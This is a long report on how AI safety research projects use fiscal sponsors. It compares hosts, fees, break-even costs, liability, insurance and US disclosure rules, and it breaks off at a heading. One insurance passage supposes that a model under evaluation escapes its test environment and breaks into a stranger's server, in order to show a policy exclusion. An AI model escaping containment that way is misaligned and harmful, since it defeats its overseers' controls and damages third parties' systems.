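The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US public charity, has long helped university groups with purchases and hiring free of charge. A professor's laboratory rarely needs a legal home, because the university provides one, but it may lack a quick way to buy software or hire a part-time assistant. In one call for applications, BERI offered examples of the help it could give, including buying equipment and food, paying for travel and hiring experts. In 2026 it advertised for an assistant to a robotics laboratory at Princeton, initially for ten hours a week. BERI would hire the assistant, who would work for the professor.

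BERI is also a fiscal sponsor. In a 2026 advertisement for a deputy director, it says it provides operational support and fiscal sponsorship to "university research groups and other projects", so teams outside universities can ask for sponsorship too. The deputy's duties include managing each project's budget, sponsorship agreement and hiring in different countries. In April 2026, BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants in 2025. Collaborations include laboratories that get help with purchasing, so the 115 is not a count of sponsored projects. BERI has very few staff. It describes the deputy's job as covering what would be five or six posts at a larger organisation, and it wants someone who could take over from the executive director within two years. Prospective projects may want to ask who would handle their payroll if a staff member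 were absent.

Manifund hosts projects in a narrower sense. People post proposals on its website, and "regrantors", who each have a budget from donors, decide which to support. The money passes through Manifold for Charity, a charity in Texas. Manifund thinks many of the best grants go to people and groups that are not charities, such as independent researchers and new organisations. A donor-advised fund would normally require each of them to find a fiscal sponsor first. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, its staff handle that step, get the agreement signed and send the money.

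As of August 2026, Manifund's *Grant Agreement* is close to Model C. Any substantial change to the project needs written approval, unspent money goes back to the charity, and the recipient may have to report every six months. The recipient is solely responsible for the work. Even after the recipient signs, the charity can decline to pay if the project does not fit the charity's mission. The regrantor judges the research, and a different person checks that the project fits the mission.

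The sums raised on Manifund are often small. Neuronpedia, a website for studying the inner workings of AI models, started there with a proposal for $2,500. *Regranting in 2026* puts the regranting programme's budget to date at $5.2 million, which is less than Rethink Priorities' projects expected to spend in 2025 alone. Manifund also provides fiscal sponsorship and makes payments for a separate scheme of small AI safety grants, as *Find funding fast* describes. Timaeus received some of its earliest money from regrantors on Manifund and has had Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor. A team like the four evaluators would probably also need both funding and a separate sponsor, because Manifund would not put any of them on a payroll.

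It is less clear whether the AI Alignment Foundation takes outside projects. The *Founder Toolkit* lists "Alignment Foundation?", with a question mark, as a fiscal sponsor. The AI Alignment Foundation's recruitment page describes it as a charity that the technology company AE Studio founded to support neglected research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. It has its own research portfolio, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others. Its most visible offer to outsiders in 2026 was a paid fellowship. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers eight weeks of full-time remote research, a $12,000 stipend, computing costs and a research manager. The foundation chooses the research direction, so fellows join its programme rather than bring their own projects. A team seeking sponsorship would have to ask whether the foundation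 offers it and on what terms.

### How the hosts compare

The table leaves out the Players Philanthropy Fund, Beacon and the AI Alignment Foundation, whose terms are less clear.

| Host | What the project is in law | Where people can work | Size or stage | What the host assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Part of the host | US and UK payrolls, and many other countries through an employer of record | Often several staff; average spending near $900,000 in 2025 | Mission, funding and merit |
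| Ashgro | Part of the host | Most countries | One researcher to a small organisation | AI safety focus, funding and charitable purpose |
| Convergence Analysis | A programme under the host's charity status | Has worked with a team in Oxford | At least $100,000 a year | Mission, charitable purpose, funding and its own capacity |
| SparkWell | A programme of Anti Entropy for up to 24 months | Set case by case | New projects that plan to become independent | Likely impact, team and fit |
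| BERI | A sponsored project, or still part of a university | Collaborations in 15 countries | From a part-time assistant upwards | Relevance to reducing existential risk |
| Manifund | A separate recipient of a grant | No employment | From a few thousand dollars | Fit with its mission; a regrantor judges the research |

A host must check that a project's purpose is charitable, but it doesn't have to judge the research. A host that selects on merit can give better advice, and its approval may reassure a donor who doesn't know the field. But it can turn away a team that a donor wants to fund. For example, a donor might think the evaluators' tests are essential, while the host thinks three other groups are already doing the same thing. Going by Ashgro's published criteria, the donor's opinion of the research would be enough.

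Hosts that do similar work themselves may also have a conflict of interest, because they could apply to the same funders as the projects they host. Convergence Analysis has its own AI safety research to fund, and Rethink Priorities was seeking up to $525,000 for a new AI Strategy team planned for 2026. The problem should be smaller at Ashgro and BERI, since neither is mainly a research organisation.

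In practice funders do much of the selection, since most hosts want to see money or a good prospect of it before they agree to sponsor a project. This can leave a new team stuck if its funder wants a host first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires independent researchers to have an agreement with a sponsor before they apply, while Rethink Priorities and Convergence Analysis want to know who is likely to fund the project. A host can solve this problem by accepting a project conditionally. Anti Entropy agreed to sponsor the AI Safety Research Fund, a proposed grantmaker, provided that it first raised some money, which the founders then sought on Manifund's website. With a similar letter from a host, the evaluators could apply to a funder without claiming that the grant was already certain.

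### How incubators differ from hosts

An incubator helps people choose, test or start a project. Some incubators are also hosts, but many never hold a project's money or employ its staff. Founders who expect an incubator to do this may finish the programme with no way to receive a grant.

Projects started by an organisation's own staff have a legal home from the first day. Rethink Priorities, for example, developed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy out of one of its research departments. Its planned AI Strategy team would look for more gaps that new projects could fill, and Davis's examples include a group that helps AI companies share safety information. The founders of such projects don't have to find a sponsor, but they start as employees working on an idea their employer has approved. This route is closed to most people with an idea for an AI safety project, because they don't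 work at an organisation that does this.

A cohort programme accepts outside founders, trains them as a group for a few weeks or months, and introduces them to mentors and funders. The founders then continue independently. The main example for technical AI safety research is Catalyze Impact's programme in London. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, participants test how well they work with possible co-founders, get advice from experienced entrepreneurs, and meet donors and investors. They can also request a stipend. The teams do not become part of Catalyze Impact, and each chooses its own legal form.

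Several similar programmes are mainly for companies. The *Founder Toolkit* lists Seldon Lab, which runs for 12 weeks in San Francisco, and 5050, a 12- to 14-week programme that helps scientists and engineers build AI safety start-ups. Entrepreneur First has a programme for technologies that defend against other technologies. Two other incubators on the list work differently. The Future of Life Foundation helps start new organisations to reduce extreme risks, and Halcyon Futures looks for leaders in business, policy and universities and helps them take on ambitious projects. The toolkit does not mention fiscal sponsorship in its descriptions of any of the five, so a founder who wants charitable grants will probably also need a host or a new charity.

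Eleven organisations took part in Catalyze Impact's pilot incubation programme in the winter of 2024–25. Of the first ten in its report, seven were or expected to be nonprofits and three were companies. Participants included Luthien, which builds tools to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and TamperSec, which makes hardware that detects tampering with AI chips. Most wanted between $50,000 and $700,000 in further funding, though TamperSec hoped for as much as $2 million. Catalyze says "a number" had already received initial money through the programme's funding network. Anchor Research, which studies how AI systems behave over days or weeks, gave its base as "US (fiscal sponsor)", so at least one team in the incubator also had a separate host.

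*AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, the plan for the pilot, defined success more exactly. At least 30% of the organisations should each raise more than $1 million within a year, which means four in a group of eleven. They should also produce good safety research within two years, for example at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences. Catalyze Impact's report came too early to test either target, and it does not say how much any organisation had raised.

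Even good figures would be hard to interpret. TamperSec's founder, for example, had been working on the company full-time since September 2024 with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Entrepreneur First and Catalyze Impact, so all three can claim some of the credit if it succeeds. It is also unclear how well the programme matched co-founders. At least seven of the eleven organisations listed a single founder when the pilot ended, but some of these founders may have preferred to work alone, or may have tried a partner and decided against it, which could also be a useful result. A better test would compare participants with similar applicants who just missed a place, and follow both groups for several years.

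### Service firms

A service firm works for projects that have their own legal entity or are about to set one up. Impact Ops, for example, sells nonprofits help with finances, recruitment and incorporation. It is not a fiscal sponsor, so a funder cannot send it a grant for the evaluators, and it won't employ them. If they founded a charity, Impact Ops could help with the paperwork and then keep the books.

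Firms and hosts are easy to confuse because the same people often work for both. SparkWell pays Impact Ops for accounting. One of SparkWell's managers co-founded Impact Ops, whose chief executive advises SparkWell. A host may also sell administrative work separately from sponsorship, as Rethink Priorities did in 2025 under a single services contract.

The choice between a fiscal sponsor and Impact Ops depends on who should carry the legal responsibility. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* warns that a fiscal sponsor's approval procedures can slow a project's decisions about money, hiring and travel. A client of Impact Ops avoids those procedures because its own board makes the decisions, but that board also has to answer to the tax authorities if Impact Ops makes a mistake in the accounts.

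## What does a host cost, and does it save money and time?

Hosts usually charge a percentage of the money they handle for a project. Published rates among hosts that take AI safety projects run from 5% to 14%. But hosts apply these rates to different amounts, so a team has to convert the fees into dollars to compare them.

### What the hosts charge

Rethink Priorities has the highest published rate, which typically starts at 14% for new projects and varies with a project's needs, complexity and scale. It doesn't say whether the rate applies to revenue or spending. Ashgro typically takes 5% to 10% of a project's total revenue, depending on the project's size, its number of employees and the complexity of its purposes. Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of what a project spends.

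SparkWell charges 7% of the money a project raises or receives, with a minimum of $10,000 over the project's whole stay, according to its *Fees* page. Players Philanthropy Fund, the large general sponsor in the group, charges 6% of each month's deposits and requires an annual budget of at least $30,000, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*. Some of its projects also pay filing fees, according to the sponsor's own *Frequently Asked Questions*.

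The table applies these rates to the four evaluators' $500,000.

| Host | Rate | Charged on | Fee | Left for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | Not published | $61,400 to $70,000 | $430,000 to $438,600 |
| Ashgro | 5% to 10% | Revenue | $25,000 to $50,000 | $450,000 to $475,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Spending | $32,700 to $35,000 | $465,000 to $467,300 |
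| SparkWell | 7%, at least $10,000 | Revenue | $35,000 | $465,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% | Deposits | $30,000 | $470,000 |

A 14% fee on $500,000 of revenue is $70,000. If the host instead charges 14% of direct costs, the costs and the fee must total $500,000. The team can then spend $500,000 ÷ 1.14, or about $438,600, and the fee is about $61,400. A rate *r* on direct costs equals *r* ÷ (1 + *r*) of revenue, so 14% of costs is about 12.3% of revenue. Similarly, the figure for Convergence Analysis is a range because its "program spend" may or may not include the fee.

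The difference is larger if a project closes early. Suppose the evaluators disband after spending half the grant. A host that charges 14% of direct costs would have earned about $30,700, while one that takes 14% of revenue on receipt would already have taken $70,000. SparkWell deducts its fee on receipt. Before signing, a team should ask whether the host refunds part of its fee when unspent money goes back to the funder.

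Minimum fees matter most to individual researchers. SparkWell's $10,000 minimum is more than 7% of the money raised by any project that raises less than about $143,000, and a researcher with a $40,000 grant would pay 25%. AI projects should also ask whether a host charges fees on donated computing credits. Players Philanthropy Fund charges nothing on gifts in kind, but a host that counted $100,000 of credits as revenue and charged 14% would bill the project $14,000 in cash.

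### How these rates compare with other fields

Fiscal Sponsor Directory finds that 42% of the US sponsors it lists charge a flat fee of 5% to 10%. Almost two-thirds of those with sliding scales fall in the same range. OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers* gives averages of 12% of revenue for Model A and 7% for Model C, citing a 2025 fact sheet by two sponsors' organisations. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* quotes 15% and 10% for projects that join after June 2026.

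By these standards, Rethink Priorities is somewhat expensive for a Model A host, and Ashgro is cheap. The directory attributes most of the variation to the range of services, and Rethink Priorities offers more of them. Government money can also raise the price. Thirty sponsors in the directory charge 12% or more to handle it, because it can bring stricter federal audit standards. The evaluators should ask about this if they hope for a government contract or grant.

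A low fee may not cover the host's costs. In the 2023 survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues, 78% of sponsors reported recovering all their costs. But among sponsors with expenses under $10 million, the survey report gives the share that did not as 48% in one place and 54% in another. These sponsors made up about two-thirds of the sample, so neither figure is easy to reconcile with the 78% unless many sponsors skipped a question. Only 54% of sponsors budgeted for and tracked the cost of their service, so many of the others were probably guessing whether they had recovered it.

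The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *As Fiscal Hosting Expands, What Philanthropy Should Know* argues that fees alone cannot pay for everything hosts do and that funders should support hosts directly. Ashgro says that fees provide most of its operating money, and it also invites donations. A project with a low-fee host may want to ask who pays the rest of the host's costs, since the fee could rise if that support ended.

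### The break-even point

An independent charity pays no sponsorship fee, but it has to do the host's work itself or pay someone else to do it. If that work costs *F* a year and the host's fee is a fraction *f* of revenue, independence is cheaper once yearly revenue exceeds *F* ÷ *f*.

Panorama Global's *Fiscal Sponsorship vs. 501(c)(3)* lists the costs that belong in *F*: staff, accounts, an audit, legal compliance, the annual tax return and running a board. *F* should also include insurance. Panorama Global, itself a host, gives no prices, and *F* will differ between a team in one American city and a team spread over three countries. The middle row of the next table assumes *F* is $100,000, which might cover a part-time operations manager, outside accountants, an audit, insurance and some legal advice. The other rows use different values of *F* to show how much the answer depends on that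 assumption.

| Yearly cost of running independently | Break-even at 6% | At 8% | At 10% | At 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $833,000 | $625,000 | $500,000 | $357,000 |
| $100,000 | $1.67 million | $1.25 million | $1 million | $714,000 |
| $200,000 | $3.33 million | $2.5 million | $2 million | $1.43 million |

With $500,000 a year and overheads of $100,000, the evaluators would save money with any of the five hosts, even at 14%. An estimate of $50,000 for running their own charity would be too low if it left out the hours their leader spent on administration in the evenings, which also belong in *F*. The $500,000 pays for four people working about 2,000 hours each, or $62.50 an hour, so ten hours of administration a week would add more than $30,000 a year.

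The formula assumes the host does everything the independent charity would otherwise pay for. Superbloom (2026) bills the project directly for needs beyond its standard services. Social Good Fund's *Project Handbook Change Log* says the host's fee does not cover some items, including a project's own legal fees, such as those for disputes with employees. NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020) notes that some sponsors also charge to vet a project before accepting it or to set it up.

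If a hosted project still has to spend *K* a year on such things, the break-even point falls to (*F* − *K*) ÷ *f*. For example, if *F* is $100,000 and a host charges 8% but leaves the team to pay $30,000 a year for recruitment and a part-time assistant, independence becomes cheaper above $875,000 of revenue instead of $1.25 million.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between two hosts. On $500,000, a 7% fee is $35,000 less than a 14% fee. The cheaper host saves the team money only if the services it lacks would cost less than $35,000. OpenGrants warns that a lower fee without payroll and insurance is "frequently more expensive".

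Overheads also grow with a project, since a bigger staff means more payroll work and more insurance. Suppose an independent charity pays $60,000 a year plus 4% of its revenue in overhead. If *f* is the host's fee, the break-even revenue is $60,000 ÷ (*f* − 4%), or $600,000 at a 14% fee and $1.5 million at 8%. At a fee of 4% or less, a project would never save money by leaving. Still, growth usually favours independence because much of the overhead is fixed. A City of Chicago guide similarly notes that percentage fees rise with a project's revenue.

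In 2024, Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated seven projects with a total forecast expenditure of $6.45 million, or about $920,000 each. At 14%, the typical starting rate for new projects, the average fee would be roughly $129,000 a year. If each project could handle its own administration for $100,000, the average project would overpay by about $29,000 a year. Some may have negotiated lower rates, though, and others may have needed more than $129,000 of administration, which is plausible for a team that hires often and needs visas. Founders may also think the difference is worth paying to avoid managing a board and an audit.

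### Costs on top of the fee

A host has to check payments before it makes them. Players Philanthropy Fund requires proof before it reimburses an expense or pays an invoice, and its projects may use only payment processors from an approved list. Since January 2026, Social Good Fund has required a written contract with every independent contractor who earns $2,000 or more in a year. Under that rule, if the evaluators wanted to pay a biologist $2,500 to check their test questions, they would first have to get a contract signed. An independent charity would need sensible controls too, but it could choose its own and change them quickly.

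If each of the four evaluators lost one hour a week to forms and these delays, the team would lose about 200 hours a year, worth $12,500 at the rate above. That is 2.5% of the grant, which would raise a 7% fee to an effective 9.5%. Only 30% of the sponsors surveyed by Petkeviciute and colleagues gave projects direct online access to their accounts, so many project leaders also have to ask how much money they have left.

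Rethink Priorities concedes that the projects it hosts have limited flexibility because they work within its processes and policies. It argues that new organisations mind this less, since they have many other decisions to make and benefit from having a working system immediately. That seems right for the evaluators' first few months, but it is less convincing for a team in its third year that knows which software and payroll arrangements it prefers.

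Fees can also add up when a grant passes through two charities. Suppose a grantmaking charity keeps 5% of a donor's $500,000 and sends the remaining $475,000 to a host that charges 14% of revenue. The host takes $66,500, and the evaluators have $408,500 to spend. The two fees total $91,500, or 18.3% of the original gift. The donor can avoid the first fee by giving directly to the host, if the donor's tax position allows it.

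Sometimes a funder's rules create the second step. Fiscal Sponsor Directory describes a Californian project that had obtained its own tax exemption but risked losing a grant because it was still sponsored by its host, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. The new charity opened a bank account, took the grant and subcontracted the work to the hosted project, which the host's director thought "so unnecessary".

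### Funders that resist hosted projects

A fee estimate is also incomplete if joining a host makes some grants harder to win. Zettas and colleagues interviewed 68 leaders of sponsors and sponsored projects, who attributed this problem mainly to funders knowing too little about fiscal sponsorship and having grant policies that restrict it.

Interviewees said that funders also misunderstand what sponsors do, and that some projects fail a geographic test because their sponsor is based somewhere other than where they work. A foundation that funds only Californian organisations might turn away a team in San Francisco whose host is in Delaware. The study recommends that funders train their staff and rewrite their guidelines, and that sponsors and funders voluntarily become more transparent.

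The researchers interviewed no funders, so the study cannot establish why funders behave this way. It also does not measure how many applications fail because of sponsorship. Some older figures give a rough idea. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory article, from about 2017, cites surveys of 1,742 sponsored arts projects, of which 125, or 7%, had met such barriers. Fractured Atlas, then the largest US sponsor, estimated that about 5% of its projects' grant applications ran into them. It said rules about the sponsor's location caused difficulty more often than outright refusal did. Most of these arts projects had budgets under $20,000, so the figures are a weak guide to what a research team with a $500,000 budget would experience.

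Some of the refusals had little reasoning behind them. The Hyde and Watson Foundation generally refused applications from sponsors. Its chairman said it preferred to deal directly with the recipient and had done so for as long as he could remember. The US Environmental Protection Agency barred sponsored projects from one grant programme to keep out large organisations posing as community groups. After Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs complained, the agency let each sponsor enter one project.

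A limit of one project per sponsor would be awkward for AI safety teams because they cluster in a few hosts. In 2024 Rethink Priorities supported at least three projects that worked entirely on AI: Apollo Research, Epoch and the Vista Institute for AI Policy. If a government research programme had the same rule, only one of the three could apply.

Attitudes have probably improved since then. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* says that many foundations and government agencies have become comfortable with the arrangement over the past decade, though misconceptions remain. The evaluators can easily check by asking their three or four most likely funders before signing with a host.

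Wording the budget differently may also help, given funders' reported resistance to fees. "Fee" is a misleading word under Model A. OpenGrants cites the lawyer Gene Takagi's explanation that the host is charging one of its own restricted funds, so the payment never leaves the organisation. The evaluators could list the same $70,000 as their share of payroll, accounting, insurance and legal compliance. But if a funder capped all such costs at 10%, the evaluators would still have to find $20,000 elsewhere.

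### How much time a host saves

Starting with a host is usually faster than founding a charity. Panorama Global says that starting with a host takes weeks to months, while the decision on a new charity's tax status alone takes more than six months on average. A foundation can pay a new organisation before that decision if it accepts the extra paperwork, so Panorama Global overstates the difference when it says that a new charity begins fundraising only afterwards. Players Philanthropy Fund contacts applicants within three to five business days. The Open Memetics Institute, a SparkWell client, says it was running "in a matter of weeks".

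These times start only once a team has found a host with room, and many hosts are full. Sponsors in the 2023 survey took in 1,944 new projects in a year and turned away 897. In the same year, 28% of them stopped accepting projects for a time, mostly because they lacked capacity. SparkWell also investigates each applicant and its potential funders, and wants evidence that funding is coming. A team that applies to three hosts one after another could lose much of the time it hoped to save.

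The value of an earlier start depends on the project. If the evaluators began six months late, their donor might wait, and they would do the same work for the same money. But if the donor's offer lapsed or new models made their tests obsolete during the delay, they could lose the whole project, and a fee of $25,000 to $70,000 looks small compared with that risk.

The evidence for work saved after launch is mainly clients' testimonials. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, says Rethink Priorities "freed hundreds of hours of work" that would otherwise have gone into operations. Chris Akin of Apollo Research says the host enabled the team to launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". Sarah Pomeranz of Consultants for Impact attributes nearly 90% of her organisation's impact over a year to her working on it full-time and its ability to hire, both of which she says the host's sponsorship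 made possible. A coordinator at AI Safety Info says Ashgro made the website possible by shielding its team from bureaucracy.

The hosts chose and published these statements, so they are unlikely to include one from a dissatisfied client. The people quoted also had reasons to be polite. Sevilla's testimonial was already in Rethink Priorities' call for 2024 projects, when it was sponsoring Epoch, so the host controlled Epoch's money at about the time Sevilla praised the host.

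Sevilla's claim of "hundreds" of hours saved is the most specific, though he gives neither an exact number nor a period. If "hundreds" means 300, the time would be worth about $18,750 at the evaluators' hourly rate. At that rate, the host would have to save 1,120 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job, to justify a $70,000 fee on time alone. But the fee also replaces bills for accountants and insurance, and a director's time may be worth far more than the average.

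Sevilla also mentions hiring rounds, which a service firm can run for an independent charity, so some of the hours he describes came from good operations staff and had little to do with sponsorship. Pomeranz's 90% has a similar problem, because without Rethink Priorities she might have found another host or founded a charity, and her organisation would then have lost only part of that impact.

A proper test would compare the launch times or survival rates of hosted projects with those of similar independent ones, but no such comparison appears to exist, in AI safety or elsewhere. Petkeviciute and colleagues describe earlier research on fiscal sponsorship as largely qualitative and anecdotal. Their own survey covers a single year and only the sponsors' side.

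Hosts prefer teams that already have funding, and those teams would do better anyway, so the survival rate of hosted projects would overstate the benefit of hosting. A fairer comparison group would be the projects that hosts turn away for lack of room, since some of the teams that a full host such as Convergence Analysis rejects are presumably as good as those it accepts. A researcher could follow both groups for two or three years and record when each project received its first grant, how many hours its leaders spent on administration, and whether it was still operating.

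## Who is liable when a hosted project goes wrong, and what must the host disclose?

Part of a host's fee pays for the host to take on legal responsibility, which a project may never need. How much the host takes on depends on the sponsorship model.

### The host's liability under each model

If a dismissed employee or an unpaid supplier of a Model A project sues, the host is the defendant. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsor Due Diligence*, the host can be liable for what a project employee does within the scope of the job, and for unlawful conduct such as copyright infringement. The City of San Diego tells sponsored applicants that the same applies to volunteers. Not knowing about the problem generally doesn't protect the host, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *The Risks of Being a Fiscal Sponsor* explains. Founders may also be personally liable for harm they themselves cause, but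 a claimant will usually pursue the host because it has more money.

A claimant who wins cannot necessarily take everything in the host's accounts. Chiodini and Colvin explain that the host's unrestricted funds, such as reserves built up from fees, are generally available. Restricted grants are harder to reach because the host holds them in trust for a stated purpose, and money for one project should generally be safe from a judgment over an unrelated one. Suppose a host has $6 million, of which $5.7 million is restricted to its projects. An uninsured judgment of $1 million would take the $300,000 reserve and leave $700,000 unpaid. The four evaluators' grant might be safe, but the host that ran their payroll would probably be insolvent.

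The protection also depends on how donors worded their gifts. If a donor put no restriction in writing, Chiodini and Colvin suggest that the host send an acknowledgment confirming that the money is only for the project.

Under Model C, the project's own entity handles employment, contracts and insurance, so the host bears fewer of its liabilities, according to The NewsLink Group (2026). The host remains responsible for choosing the recipient, paying it and meeting the funder's terms. But a host that gets too involved can lose some of this protection. If it also does the project's paperwork, suppliers may not know which of the two owes them money. It may also become a joint employer of the project's staff. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026) notes that an organisation can be a joint employer of people it neither hired nor paid, and that the federal test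 under discrimination law focuses on control. A Model C host that insists on approving every dismissal may therefore take on liability as an employer.

Under Model L, a court can "pierce the veil" and make the host pay the company's debts if the two were not really separate. Courts check for proper formalities and separate accounts, and in many states they also consider whether the host ran the company day to day and whether the company had far too little capital. The last factor is a problem for a grant-funded project, which may have little money beyond next month's salaries. The state where the company was formed also matters, because courts apply its law. Chiodini and Colvin describe courts in Delaware and Nevada as reluctant to pierce the veil and those in California as more willing.

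The host also has to supervise the company without running it, and watch for campaigning or excessive pay that could bring tax penalties or threaten its own tax exemption. Since restricted funds already have some protection, Chiodini and Colvin think Model L may be worth its cost only for hosts that have large unrestricted assets or strongly want extra security.

### Which claims are likely

The most likely claim against a research host is probably about employment. In a letter attached to ANI's *Directors & Officers Liability Policy* (2022), the insurer says that well over 90% of claims against the directors and officers of 501(c)(3) nonprofits concern employment, typically wrongful dismissal, discrimination or harassment. The figure leaves out claims under other policies, such as those for injuries, and the insurer also uses the letter to advertise its advice service. Still, its explanation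 is plausible: nonprofits mostly get into trouble by not following their own personnel policies exactly. If the evaluators' leader dismissed someone on the spot when the host's handbook required a written warning first, the former employee would have a good argument against the host.

Joining a host can also bring a small team under laws that would not otherwise apply to it. Federal discrimination law generally covers employers with 15 or more employees. Four evaluators with their own charity would be below that number, but under Model A they count as part of the host's staff.

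The host signs a project's contracts, so if the evaluators run up an $80,000 cloud computing bill with $20,000 left in their budget, the provider can demand the full amount from the host. Nonprofit Law Blog warns that collaborating with another organisation may legally create a partnership, in which the host could be liable for the whole of a debt incurred by the other organisation.

A data breach could be expensive even for a small team. Suppose the evaluators pay 200 people to attempt their tests, and a thief copies those people's names and bank details. State law would require the host to notify them, and they might bring claims against it. If the thief also took information about an unreleased model, the host could have breached its confidentiality agreement with the developer.

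The risk from published research is much harder to estimate. If a criminal used the evaluators' paper on pathogens, a victim who sued the host would have to show that the evaluators were careless and that the paper caused the harm. The causal link would be hard to prove if the same information was available elsewhere, and the criminal's own decision would weaken it further. No such lawsuit against an AI safety project's host appears to be on record, which may only mean that the field is young. Tools carry a more ordinary risk. A company might pay the evaluators to test its product, release it because of a faulty result and sue for its losses. Free software licences usually disclaim such liability, but a contract for paid work does so only if the host negotiates that term.

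### What insurance and indemnities cover

No single insurance policy covers all of this. The table is based on the policy types listed by CalNonprofits Insurance Services (2026) and in Blue Avocado's *What Nonprofits Need to Know About Fiscal Sponsorships* (2024).

| What goes wrong | Policy most likely to pay | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor is injured at a workshop | General liability | Injuries to employees and volunteers need separate cover |
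| A dismissed researcher alleges discrimination | Employment practices liability | All projects may share one yearly limit |
| A client loses money because of a faulty evaluation | Professional liability | The host may not have this cover |
| A thief copies participants' data | Cyber | Other policies may exclude the claim |
| A criminal uses a published method | Unclear | Depends on the harm and on each policy's exclusions |

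General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, so it is less suited to a research team than to a project like a summer camp. Social Good Fund carries general liability, workers' compensation, and directors' and officers' insurance, but tells projects that provide professional services that they will probably need more coverage. Paid evaluations might count as a professional service.

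The ANI policy shows how specific the exclusions can be. ANI sold it to a small Florida foundation for $2,068 a year, with a limit of $1 million per wrongful act and $1 million for the whole year. It excludes claims arising from unauthorised access to any computer system. If a model the evaluators were testing escaped its test environment and broke into a stranger's server, the policy would not cover the resulting claims. It also excludes nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, which an insurer might cite in a dispute over the pathogen paper.

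A host's insurance may also not cover its projects at all unless the host has told the insurer about them. Under the ANI policy, cover for fiscal sponsorship begins only after the host has signed a written agreement with the project, supplied any information the insurer requests and paid any extra premium. Nonprofits Insurance Alliance's *Fiscal Sponsorships Made Clear* describes similar terms. The insurer must approve each new project and receive an updated list every year, and it insures only Models A and C, so a Model L host would need another insurer. The evaluators should therefore ask for written confirmation that the insurer has accepted their project, and not start work before the agreement is signed.

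Some hosts charge for insurance separately from their fee. Tides sends each project a yearly bill based on factors such as its revenue and number of employees.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, so its value depends on how much the person or organization making it can pay. A Model A project cannot indemnify the host it belongs to. Adler & Colvin's *Successor Liability in a Model A Fiscal Sponsorship* (2011) suggests that a host taking over an existing project could require the project's leaders to indemnify it personally. Few researchers would agree to this, and their savings would cover little of a $1 million judgment.

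Indemnities make more sense under Model C, where the project has its own entity and insurance. Mott and Lazanich, in *Fiscal Sponsorships*, recommend that the project indemnify the host and name it as an "additional insured" on its general liability policy. The insurance probably protects the host more than the indemnity does, because the insurer can pay even if the project has run out of money.

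If founders set up a corporation to sign a Model A agreement and the corporation's negligence causes harm, the host's board may feel obliged to sue it, according to Nonprofit Law Blog. Using an informal committee instead, as in the Social Impact Commons template, makes such a lawsuit less likely.

### Why risk grows with the number of projects

A project at a Model A host is also exposed to lawsuits over the host's other projects. If each of *n* projects has an independent yearly chance *p* of causing a claim that ties up the whole host, the chance of at least one such claim in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 12 projects and a 1% chance for each, that is about 11% a year, or about 30% over three years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the real rate for AI safety projects.

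In this example, the evaluators' own work has a 1% chance of tying up the host, while the other 11 projects together have a 10.5% chance of doing so. A careful team could do little about most of its risk except choose its host well.

The formula gives implausible results for very large hosts. At 1% per project, a host with 600 projects would have a 99.8% chance of paralysis every year, yet sponsors of that size keep operating. Either their projects are much safer than assumed, or a large host can settle a claim without disrupting its other projects. The 600-project host would have the same 11% yearly risk as the 12-project host only if the chance per project were about 0.02%. A team's risk therefore depends on the host's ability to absorb a claim as well as its number of projects.

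Insurance helps less if projects share a coverage limit. Two covered claims of $700,000 each in one year would exceed the $1 million yearly limit in the ANI policy by $400,000. Claims are also not always independent, because projects with a common donor can all get into trouble at once. This happened at Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted many projects, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sought its donations back.

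Pooling also has benefits, since a host with lawyers and reserves may easily handle a lawsuit that would close a four-person charity. Before joining, the evaluators could ask what the other projects do, how large the host's unrestricted reserve is, what its yearly insurance limits are, and whether anyone has made a claim in the past few years.

### What the public can see now

Readers can answer few of those questions from a host's Form 990, because the form still does not require details of sponsorship, according to EisnerAmper (2026). If the evaluators joined Ashgro under Model A, their $500,000 would simply be part of Ashgro's totals. Some hosts volunteer more. Rethink Priorities, for example, described its projects in its return for 2023.

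Some Model C grants are easier to trace. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, a charity that files the full form must name each US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 and report the amount and purpose. For grants to individuals in the United States, it reports only the type of grant, the number of recipients and the total. For grants to foreign organisations, it reports the region, purpose and amount, but not the recipient's name. The public could therefore identify the evaluators if they formed a US nonprofit, but not if they took the money as individuals or through a London company. The host lists a Model L company by name in a schedule of its related organisations.

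In 2026 the US government and members of Congress proposed several changes to these rules. None had taken effect by early December.

| Proposal | Main change | Latest known step | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9721, with a Senate counterpart | Disclosure of each arrangement and taxes on improper conduits | House committee approval on 22 July 2026 | Tax years beginning after 2027 |
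| SPONSOR Act (S. 3942) | Liability for certain acts connected with sponsored work | Referral to the Senate Finance Committee | No date in the bill |
| Treasury's revision of Form 990 | New questions about sponsorship | Inclusion in the guidance plan of 29 September 2026 | Probably several years away |

In late October, Nonprofit Law Blog described H.R. 9721 as a proposal, and no floor vote appears to have followed by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

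### H.R. 9721

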